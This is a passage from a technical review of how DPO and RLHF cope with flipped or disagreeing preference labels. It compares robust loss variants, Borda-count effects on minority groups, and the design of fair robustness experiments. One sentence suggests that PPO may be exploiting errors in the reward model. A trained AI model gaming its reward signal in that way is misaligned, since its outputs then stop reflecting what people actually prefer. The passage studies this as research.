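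In Kong and colleagues' tests, whether rDPO beat DPO depended on the dataset rather than the model. With phi-2, rDPO beat DPO by 30 points on Golden HH when 40% of labels were flipped, but it did worse than DPO on OpenAssistant at all four flip rates. *PLC-DPO* found a similar difference between datasets. With no added flips, rDPO won an average of 78.9% of comparisons with DPO on Golden HH across several models and tests, but only between 45% and 49% on three other datasets.

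One explanation is that the chosen answers in Golden HH are much better than the rejected ones in a recognizable way. The model could then learn a general rule, and the updates from correct and flipped labels would cancel as the theory requires. On a dataset with subtler differences, the model would have to memorize more individual pairs, and rDPO's stronger updates would then hurt the model. None of these papers tested this explanation directly.

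The rDPO figures in *PLC-DPO* may not be for the method that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, because the list of baselines credits the name to a different paper, about separating length from quality in DPO. Chance also affects the scores. When the researchers retrained DPO itself with three random seeds on UltraFeedback and compared the results with one fixed DPO model, the average score over three tests was about 45%, where 50% means parity. rDPO's 44.4% on Nectar could therefore be due to chance. Its 40.2% on another dataset with 20% flips is harder to attribute to chance.

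ROPO's results vary more than chance can explain. Trained on Nectar without added label flips, it won only 25.9% of comparisons with DPO. It won 56.5% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.3% with 30% flipped. On a second dataset, it won 50.3% without added flips and 68.7% with 30% flipped. ROPO may have done poorly on Nectar without added flips because it always discards a fifth of the pairs. When few labels are wrong, that means discarding good pairs, which may be the difficult ones the model could learn most from. ROPO is risky for someone who doesn't know how noisy their data is, since it could be one of the best choices or the worst.

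Softening the labels, as cDPO does, has the weakest record. In Wang and colleagues' tests with added flips, cDPO's average was slightly below DPO's for both base models. It did better against patterned flips. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Xu and colleagues' small Pythia-1B model had a win rate of 67.1% with cDPO and 64.4% with DPO.

### Estimating the flip rate

Most of these corrections need a flip rate, which can't be determined from the labels of a single pair alone. If 74% of the recorded labels favor one response, the true preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 20%, 80% with a flip rate of 10%, or 74% with no flips. Estimating the flip rate therefore requires an assumption or outside information.

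Researchers usually choose the assumed flip rate by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic-HH and chose 0.1. The held-out labels can be noisy too. When a share $\varepsilon$ of them is flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of $a$ has a measured accuracy of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$, so the better model still scores higher. But accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores higher, whereas the assumed flip rate mainly affects the size of the gap, so many rates may look equally good. If the labeling errors are systematic, this procedure can favor a worse model, because a model that has learned the annotators' bias will predict their held-out labels better.

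PerpCorrect estimates the flip rate more directly, from the relative size of its two bell curves, but it needs clean pairs at the start. FA-DPO estimates the rates during training without clean pairs. It relies on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, and on mistakes following the features in its regression. If annotators sincerely disagree more about long answers, the regression cannot distinguish those disagreements from flips.

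PLC-DPO does not need a global flip rate, and its flip weights should not be read as one. The weights averaged 26.5% when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, and 47% when they flipped 30%. They rose with the noise but were far too high to use as estimates of it. According to *PLC-DPO*, the weights guide training and do not certify which labels are wrong.

A team collecting new data can avoid much of this guesswork by including some pairs with an undisputed answer. The error rate on these pairs, say 8%, is an estimate of how often annotators misclick or fail to read. It is a poor guide to their error rate on difficult pairs, which may be far higher.

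### Why a paper's own method tends to win

In every row of the table above, the paper's proposed method ranks first. These methods cannot all be the best, and several ordinary features of the experiments help explain the pattern.

Researchers usually test a method on the kind of noise it assumes. rDPO assumes random flips, and Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels at random. FA-DPO assumes that flips follow a logistic regression on features of the pair, and Xu and colleagues used such a regression to create them. They made the task harder by giving the fitted regression only length as a feature, but they flipped every pair whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the flips still followed a regular pattern. FA-DPO's accuracy with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback was higher at 40% flips (70.8%) than at 10% (67.2%), which suggests that the flips were not hard to detect.

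The methods also differ in what data they get and how they use it. PerpCorrect uses its clean pairs to reverse labels, while the competing losses use theirs only to choose a flip rate. ROPO trains on newly generated answers that its competitors don't have. It beat DPO by 16 points on summaries even when no label flips were added. *ROPO* interprets this gap as a sign of how noisy the original labels are, but the new answers and repeated filtering may have helped for reasons unrelated to label noise.

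A paper may not run competing methods at their best settings. In *ROPO*'s tests on UltraFeedback with no added flips, cDPO scored 76.3% with Mistral-7B and DPO scored 90.6%. Slightly softening the labels should not lower the score by 14 points, and cDPO with a small enough $\varepsilon$ is almost identical to DPO. Wang and colleagues tuned every method they compared and found much smaller gaps between the leading methods. With Llama-3.2-3B, UDPO averaged 85.9%, Dr. DPO 85.3% and rDPO 84.7%.

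A method's results in papers that propose competing methods are therefore more informative than its results in the paper that introduced it. In those competing papers, rDPO helps on some datasets when labels are flipped at random, and ROPO helps when the noise is heavy. UDPO, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO are too new for other researchers to have tested them much.

### The implication for plain DPO

The experiments on these methods are evidence that plain DPO is not robust to wrong labels. In nearly every test, across different models, datasets and judges, unmodified DPO performed worse as more labels were flipped. The existence of these methods alone would not show this, since researchers who propose a fix have a reason to look for a problem.

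The repairs don't give DPO an advantage over RLHF either, because reward models can use them too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain reward models' scores by an average of 14.5 points and plain DPO's by 17.1. With the corrected losses, the drops were 8.4 and 9.5 points. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the unbiased loss brought both methods' scores to between 90% and 91% with 40% of the labels flipped, although the two scores measure different things. In both experiments, correcting the loss mattered at least as much as the choice between RLHF and DPO.

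Modified versions of DPO are robust on some datasets and to some kinds of error, mostly random label flips at a rate the developer can estimate. This robustness does not extend to the standard DPO loss, which makes no allowance for wrong labels. Someone who says that DPO is robust may mean one of the modified versions.

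## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

RLHF and DPO both turn pooled labels into one ranking, even when annotators want different things. Pooled labels show how many people chose each answer, but not who they were or how much they cared. Corrections for flipped labels can make the result worse by treating a minority's choices as mistakes.

### When the minority's labels are right

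Suppose 74% of annotators prefer a detailed summary, 26% prefer a brief one, and nobody makes an error. An rDPO loss with an assumed flip rate of 0.2 still raises the 74% to 90%, as it did in the flatmates example, where some labels had been swapped. Since no labels are swapped here, the correction discards more than half of the minority's real support.

The damage can be greater when the minority cares more. Suppose 55% of annotators mildly prefer A, valuing it 1 point more than B, and 45% strongly prefer B, valuing it 10 points more than A. On average, B leads by 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95 points. But if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, 55% of the labels favor A, and the learned gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, in A's favor. With beta at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer 50%, both RLHF and DPO produce a policy that writes A 88% of the time. The labels would be the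 same if the majority had cared strongly and the minority hardly at all. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 0.2 raises A's share to 97%, and correcting for 0.45 eliminates B.

Pooling can also cancel preferences out, even when every annotator has a definite preference. Suppose three equal groups have the cyclic rankings described earlier (A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B), so that each answer beats the next by two to one. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's proportions at every value of beta. If the reference model produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, a policy trained with either method does the same.

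A flip correction can't help here. Assuming a flip rate of one third would imply that everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no annotator believes, and the three scores would still be equal. Changing how often each pair appears in the dataset breaks the tie, but arbitrarily. If the dataset has twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A's score rises 0.27 above B's, with C halfway between. At beta 0.1, a policy that initially produced all three equally often would then produce A about 75% of the time.

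### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general rule behind these examples. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, they prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count:

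$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labels that favor $a$ over $b$. This is essentially the Borda voting rule, which gives a candidate points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. It appears here because the best fit matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins.

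The Borda ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average score if annotators' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless scoring can meet these conditions, but differences in values often don't, because they concentrate on particular answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

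Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average score, even with unlimited comparisons. They caution that letting strong preferences always win could be dangerous, since it would cater to the people with the most extreme views. They also warn that a Borda rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can mark A's closest rival as worse than answers they actually like less.

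### One policy for mixed groups

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to DPO's implicit rewards and ask what would let a single policy maximize the average score across groups. One of their examples concerns summaries. Three equal groups score them as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
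| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average score, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. If each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. If beta is 0.1 and the starting model produces each length equally often, a model trained the standard way would produce medium summaries 36% of the time. The policy that maximizes the average score with the same KL penalty would produce them less than 2% of the time.

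The Borda ranking also depends on which answers the dataset compares, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys by estimating each political group's scores for the response options. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels are not enough to learn the ranking by average score. It helps to know which labels came from the same person. Suppose the labels on a pair of responses split evenly. If everyone is indifferent, two labels from the same person on that pair will match half the time. If annotators form two firm camps, the two labels will always match. The researchers use this information to estimate how much preferences vary and to approximately correct DPO's loss.

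The groups' average preference can be recovered exactly if every group labels every pair, but the method discards most of the data. Suppose A leads B by 1 point for one group, and B leads A by 3 points for another group of equal size, so B leads by 1 on average. The two groups vote together for A 3.5% of the time and for B 25.6% of the time. The natural log of 25.6/3.5 is about 2, and dividing by the number of groups gives B's average lead of 1. Unanimous votes reflect the strength of each preference because a group with a stronger preference votes against it less often. The method ignores the votes from the other 71% of the time, when the groups disagree.

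Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct training loss that reliably finds the best average policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. If four groups were each evenly split on a pair, they would vote unanimously only one time in eight.

This is a limitation of training a policy directly on labels from mixed groups. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group, using all of that group's labels. They can then average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the dataset, and train the policy on it with DPO, without needing reinforcement learning.

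In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated groups that cared only about length, a standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO on 67.4%. Training on unanimous votes raised both figures by 4.3 points. The researchers resampled votes on each pair until the groups agreed, so this test doesn't show how much discarding data would hurt accuracy.

### Why annotators disagree

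Real disagreements are rarely labeled by group. In the hand-checked samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found many sensible causes besides length and errors. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and taste in creative writing to 14% and 22%. In one underspecified prompt, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server, and the other displayed its command prompt. In MultiPref, a fifth of disagreements involved two refusals that differed only in how they refused.

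Standard reward models miss these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on either the majority label or every annotator's label, then tested whether small score gaps identified divided pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Random guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the one trained on every label 0.44. Keeping the dissenting labels made the model less confident in general, but didn't help it identify the pairs people disagree on.

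An AI judge also named a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed (74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of its agreed ones). A win rate from such a judge can therefore penalize a model for taking the less popular side of a legitimate disagreement.

Forcing annotators to choose one answer may also hide how much they agree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. If the prompt asked when the country became independent, for instance, people could reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people who judged them.

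That figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if those acceptances had been spread at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Better evidence comes from the participants' written reasons, some of which reflect coherent local or cultural views. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which recording only one winner per prompt would hide.

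### What the alternatives would choose

The proposed responses to disagreement pursue different goals. For the three groups of summary readers, they would favor the following:

| Approach | Favored summary | Information needed beyond pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO | Medium, narrowly | None |
| Highest average score | Short and long equally | Which labels come from the same person or group |
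| Penalty for divisive answers | Medium, if the penalty is large enough | How much scores vary between people |
| Protection of the worst-off group | Medium | Each group's scores, on a common scale |
| Personal models | Each group's favorite | Who the annotators and users are |
| Weighting by consensus | Medium | Several labels per pair, ideally with annotator identities |

Several of these approaches favor medium summaries, as standard training does, but for different reasons. Choosing between them is partly a decision about fairness, which experiments can't settle.

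### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and its loss on a pair where an annotator chose $a$ over $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

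where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive answer should receive a large $s$. Zhang and colleagues' version of this approach raised the AUROC for finding divided pairs in MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. This is better than chance but still misses many disagreements.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons cannot determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They propose adding two labels to each answer, one for whether it passes a low quality threshold and one for whether it passes a high one.

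Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people would place an answer above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Using two thresholds therefore shows that people disagree more about the second answer. In the experiments, however, external reward models or AI judges supplied these labels, so the estimated spread may partly reflect peculiarities of those models instead of differences between people.

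Developers can use the spread to avoid answers that some people would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic-HH, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range did so for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers didn't test a policy trained on these scores.

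*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar penalty after training, when choosing among several candidate answers, so it works with a policy from either RLHF or DPO. A simplified version of the rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean score. In the summary example, short and long summaries average 1.33 with a standard deviation of 1.89, while medium ones score 1 with every group, so medium summaries win once the multiple exceeds 0.18. The penalty protects people from answers they would hate, but it can also keep them from getting answers they would love.

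### Worst-off groups and personal models

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward, and proposes maximizing the score of the worst-served group instead. Given the summary scores above, this favors medium summaries, because the third group gets nothing from summaries of any other length.

Shirali and colleagues object that labels cannot determine which group is worst off. Adding 10 points to the third group's scores would not change its choices, but that group would no longer be the worst off, and the best policy would switch to writing short summaries half the time and long ones the other half. A developer could set a common zero point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference model, but choosing one is a value judgment. The rule also gives great weight to whichever group scores lowest, so it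 can do harm if that group consists of careless annotators.

Training a separate model for each person avoids the need for a compromise, but leaves each model with little data. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels per pair from a pool of 227 annotators, or about 184 labels per person. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, reward models needed roughly 2,000 labels to improve much on chance. Grouping similar people or sharing most of a model between them reduces this problem. Shirali and colleagues add that a developer may not know a user's type, and that a shared policy may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

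### Weighting pairs by consensus

Huang and colleagues keep a single policy but give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), has two stages. It first uses expectation–maximization to infer a "true" preference for each pair and each annotator's tendency to report it correctly. It removes pairs that it infers to be ties. It then multiplies the DPO loss on each remaining pair by

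$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda}+1\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\lambda$ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one pair 0.64 and a three-to-two pair 0.51.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from inferring the labels, since consensus weighting alone reached only 35.8%. The method also worked on HelpSteer2, but that dataset has no annotator identities, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator.

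One objection to this method is that it silences minorities. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that disagreement reflects the plurality of human values and that preserving it is an end in itself. RGPO's mathematics gives some grounds for concern. Suppose an annotator consistently likes brief answers when most others like detailed ones. The first stage may estimate that this person votes for B on 80% of the pairs where A is truly better, and on only 20% of the pairs where B is. This annotator's sincere vote for B then counts as evidence for A, multiplying the inferred odds in favor of A by four.

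A dissenter's low reliability score also makes a disputed pair look more settled. If four annotators with reliability 0.7 choose A and one with reliability 0.3 chooses B, the pair's weight rises from 0.64 to 0.75. From votes alone, the method cannot distinguish a careless dissenter from one with different taste.

Huang and colleagues reply that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer. A better defense is that RGPO overrides dissenters less than ordinary majority voting does. Majority voting trains on a three-to-two pair as strongly as on a unanimous one, while RGPO gives the split pair less weight. RGPO also classified 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and so left many disputed pairs out of training.

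This defense protects large minorities better than small ones. A pair with a four-to-one vote still gets 72% of the weight of a unanimous pair, and training always pushes toward the majority's answer. A smaller weight slows that push but doesn't change where training ends up. Keeping all five votes as separate labels does change it, because the dissenting vote limits the gap between the two answers. Leaving a pair out isn't neutral either, because the policy's behavior then depends on the reference model and the other pairs.

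Consensus weighting is therefore easier to justify for factual questions, where agreement among reliable annotators is evidence of the truth, than for questions of taste. Huang and colleagues report only an overall win rate for their benchmarks, so we can't tell how much consensus weighting harms minorities. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* suggests measuring "minority regret", which is how much a group loses compared with having a model aligned to its own preferences. It also recommends publishing each annotator's labels, because nobody outside the project could identify the groups that lose without them.

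## What evidence would show that a method is robust?

A convincing test of the claim would train PPO and DPO policies on the same preference pairs and compare how much quality each loses as the labels get worse. Existing models and datasets are enough for this test, but none of the main studies has run it in full.

### A fair comparison

Suppose researchers have 20,000 preference pairs and one model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. They make five versions of the dataset, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels swapped. On each version, they train a reward model, use it to train a PPO policy, and separately train a DPO policy. PPO draws its prompts from the same 20,000 pairs, so it gets no extra prompts.

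The starting model should not already have been trained on the preference pairs used in the test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on preferred answers, which is common practice. If those answers come from the pairs whose labels the researchers later flip, the starting model may already be more likely to produce the original winners, which could hide some of the damage from the flipped labels. Fine-tuning on separate prompts avoids the problem.

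Both methods also need tuning at every noise level, because the best settings change with label quality. Ye and colleagues, for example, found that a low beta helped DPO with a reliable judge and hurt it with an unreliable one. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of trial settings, say twelve, at each flip rate. PPO takes more computing time per trial, so researchers should report the time used and add a comparison that allows DPO the same total as PPO.

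The validation labels used for tuning also matter. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), every method could be tuned on clean validation data. The results show what each method can achieve with such data, but a team with only noisy labels may choose worse settings. Reporting results from tuning on clean labels and on noisy ones would show how much of a method's robustness depends on having clean labels.

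Finally, each quality score needs to be reported with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A high enough beta makes any method look robust because it keeps the policy close to the reference model. Such a policy gains little from the labels, so it loses little when they get worse.

### Separating the causes

If one method turns out to be more robust, a comparison of PPO and DPO alone can't show whether the reason is PPO's use of fresh answers or its reward model. Four further arms can:

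| Arm | Source of the answers | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Noisy annotator |
| DPO on fresh answers | Policy in training | Noisy annotator |
| DPO on relabeled pairs | Dataset | Reward model |
| DPO on fresh answers, relabeled | Policy in training | Reward model |
| PPO | Policy in training | Reward model |
| Best-of-20 | Starting model | Reward model |

If DPO declines less on relabeled pairs than on the original ones, the reward model is averaging out errors. If it declines less on fresh answers, the advantage comes from training on the policy's own outputs. If DPO with both changes performs like PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm adds little. There is some theoretical reason to expect fresh answers to matter. Shi and colleagues show that DPO with new pairs gathered during training can outperform both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward model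 and the policy are equally limited.

If best-of-20 sampling still performs well when 30% of the preference labels are flipped, but PPO's performance collapses, PPO is probably exploiting errors in the reward model.

In the relabeling arm, a reward model that relabels its own training pairs may repeat wrong labels it has memorized. To prevent this, the researchers can split the pairs in half, train a reward model on each half, and use each model to relabel the other half. The arm that runs DPO on fresh answers needs an annotator who can label them during training, with the same error rate as before. In a simulation, a gold reward model can do this if some of its choices are reversed. The total number of annotator labels should stay at 20,000 so that this arm doesn't benefit from extra data.

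### Different errors at the same rate

A comparison between kinds of error is fair only if they have the same overall flip rate. Gao and colleagues matched the rates by drawing 1,000 pairs and raising the noise setting in steps of 0.01 until the target share of labels had flipped. The same approach works for errors concentrated on near-ties and for systematic errors. For instance, if the longer answer is worse in 40% of pairs, marking it as better in half of those pairs produces a 20% flip rate, with every error favoring the longer answer.

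The simulations by Luo and colleagues show how much the pattern of errors can matter. They used a simple model in which a weighted sum of features determines the true preference, and averaged the results over flip rates from 10% to 40%. With correct labels, their two designs were about equally hard. The table gives the error in the estimated weights relative to their true size, and the angle between the estimated and true weights, which shows whether the method has learned to value the right features:

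| Method | Random flips: error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

DPO learned a preference for the feature behind the systematic flips, even though that feature was unrelated to the true preference. rDPO corrected the strength of the preferences but left their direction as wrong as before. An experiment with only random flips would have greatly overstated how useful rDPO is against systematic errors.

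Real datasets contain several kinds of error at once, a case Gao and colleagues left for future work. At least one arm of the experiment should therefore mix them, for example by combining random label flips with a bias toward long answers.

A 50% random flip rate is useful as a control because it makes the labels uninformative. If a policy trained on those labels still beats its starting model, the improvement must come from something other than the labels, such as the judge's bias toward a style that training happens to produce. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which uses labels that compare the strength of two preferences, tests flip rates of 10%, 30% and 50% but counts only the first two as tests of robustness.

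### One vote, the majority or the full split

Artificial flips cannot reproduce real disagreement, so this part of the experiment needs several people's labels on the same pair. A single label reveals little about its own reliability. Luo and colleagues calculate how often even someone who knew the true scores would fail to tell a flipped label from a correct one, if both were equally likely beforehand:

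$$\text{chance of error} = \frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the two answers. The chance is 5% for a gap of 3 but 27% for a gap of 1.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several votes per pair. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that a recent update to the dataset added the individual annotations. HelpSteer3 also contains split votes. Fang and colleagues have used all three datasets to train reward models for PPO.

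In PRISM, by contrast, about 1,400 users judged answers in their own conversations, so most pairs have only one vote and no majority can be calculated. But PRISM includes 77 pieces of information about each user, so it is well suited to comparing groups. Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's labels together when they split the data. Otherwise, a model could be tested on people whose tastes it had already learned in training.

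With MultiPref, the researchers can train each method on three versions of the same pairs. Suppose three annotators choose answer A and one chooses B. The single-vote version draws one of the four votes at random, and the majority version records only A. The full-split version keeps the proportions in the loss:

$$-0.75\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now A's lead under the model.

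The single vote goes to A three times out of four, so its average loss equals that of the full split. With unlimited data, the two versions would produce the same policy. Any gap between them in practice comes from having only one label per pair, and a method that tolerates inconsistent labels should keep that gap small. The majority version has a different target because it treats A as the winner for everyone. Comparing it with the full split shows the effect of discarding the minority's votes.

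Pairs with two votes on each side have no majority. Removing them from only the majority version would make it differ from the other two in its pairs as well as its labels, so the researchers should remove them from all three versions or break the ties by coin toss.

The full split also uses about 42,000 labels, four times as many as the 10,461 in the single-vote version. A fourth version could use all the votes on a random quarter of the pairs. This would cost the same as one vote on every pair, so comparing the two would show a team with a fixed budget whether to buy more votes per pair or more pairs.

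### What to measure

The main result should be a curve of model quality against flip rate, measured against a fixed opponent. *PLC-DPO* shows why the opponent matters. In one test, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with exact ties, and their method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. This is good evidence that the method handles ties better than DPO, but the lead would also grow if both methods got worse and DPO got worse faster.

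Luo and colleagues instead compared every policy with DPO policies trained on the unflipped labels. As they raised the share of flipped labels from zero to 30%, standard DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% to 34.5%, while their own method's rose from 52.8% to 55.1%. Because the opponent was fixed, the results show both DPO's decline and the new method's small advantage before any labels were flipped.

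A method can lose fewer points of win rate to noise than another method and still keep a smaller share of its improvement. Suppose noise lowers one method's win rate against the starting model from 80% to 70%, and another's from 65% to 58%. The second method loses 7 points and the first loses 10, but the second keeps only 53% of its lead over a 50% win rate, while the first keeps 67%. Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results, and report both.

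A second measure is the flip rate at which the trained policy no longer beats the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that DPO reached this point between 45% and 50% with artificial noise. Methods can differ little on this measure when flips are random, since no method can learn from labels when 50% are flipped. Systematic errors could make training harmful at much lower flip rates.

The spread across random seeds helps to separate robustness from training stability. If PPO runs vary as much with the original labels as with 30% of them flipped, the flips are not causing the variation. Each seed should use a new random set of flipped pairs, and both methods should train on the same set. The results should include runs that collapse, because leaving them out would make the less stable method look better than it is.

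When people disagree, results should be reported by group. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and both initially prefer the model's answers 60% of the time. If training raises that rate to 66% in the large group and lowers it to 40% in the small one, the average is 60.8%, so training appears to have done no harm. Measuring minority regret would reveal the harm to the small group. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* also proposes measuring "pluralism fidelity", how closely the model's range of answers matches the range people give.

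### Noisy tests and imperfect judges

Errors in the test labels can make a good model look mediocre. If a model ranks 85% of pairs correctly and a quarter of the test labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

$$0.85\times0.75 + 0.15\times0.25 = 67.5\%$$

At this flip rate, random errors also halve the measured difference between any two models, so detecting it takes at least four times as many test pairs.

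Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the wrong ones all favor the longer answer. A model that ignores length and is right on 85% of pairs will agree with only 67.5% of the labels. Another model has learned the annotators' bias, so it is right on 85% of the correctly labeled pairs but only 15% of the mislabeled ones. Its true accuracy is 67.5%, but it agrees with 85% of the labels.

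Accuracy may not show that a reward model has become less confident, even when the test labels are correct. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend that papers introducing a preference dataset report how well the dataset withstands flipped labels and how well calibrated the resulting reward model is.

A gold reward model is a convenient judge because it can score any number of answers, but a different model should label the training data. A second judge is a useful check because the measured improvement can vary widely from one judge to another. *PLC-DPO* reports that its 7-billion-parameter policy beat the DPO baseline on 80 prompts 76.9% of the time when a reward model judged the answers, and 61.3% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

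Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, avoid most of this uncertainty. They are the best tasks for studying factual errors, but they can't be used to study effects on tone, length or differences in taste. For questions that need judgment, new labels from experts who don't know which method wrote each answer are the most credible. These labels are expensive, and 500 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so experts are more useful for checking an automatic judge than for measuring the whole curve. In particular, they can check whether the judge makes the same mistakes about both methods' answers.

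### How many prompts and training runs

Small test sets cannot detect modest differences in robustness. To compare two win rates near 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, the number of prompts per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\times0.25\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss at a 50% win rate, and the factor of 2 accounts for uncertainty in both win rates. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,400 prompts per arm, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,600.

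These figures assume the two policies' results are independent. If both policies answer the same prompts against the same opponent, they will tend to win on the same prompts, so fewer are needed. A correlation of 0.5 between their results halves the number of prompts required.

Testing the claim about RLHF and DPO is harder because it requires comparing two declines in win rate. Each decline is the difference between two win rates, so the result depends on four uncertain numbers. Detecting a 3-point difference between the declines takes about 8,700 prompts per win rate, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 3,100.

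The simpler formula for two independent win rates puts the smallest detectable difference at about 4.4 points for the 2,000 prompts in Luo and colleagues' language-model test, and about 8 points for the 654 test examples that Kong and colleagues used from Golden HH. The flip test in the main text of *PLC-DPO* uses the set of 80 prompts, for which the smallest detectable difference is about 22 points, so the rise from 65.6% at a 10% flip rate to 71.3% at 20% could easily be chance.

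More prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between two methods' declines in win rate would take about eight seeds for each method at each flip rate, even with unlimited prompts. Luo and colleagues' experiment used three seeds each, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. Testing two methods at five flip rates with eight seeds would take 80 final training runs for random flips alone. Running eight seeds only at 0% and 30% would take 32 runs, and the rates between could use fewer seeds.

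### Results that would confirm or refute the claim

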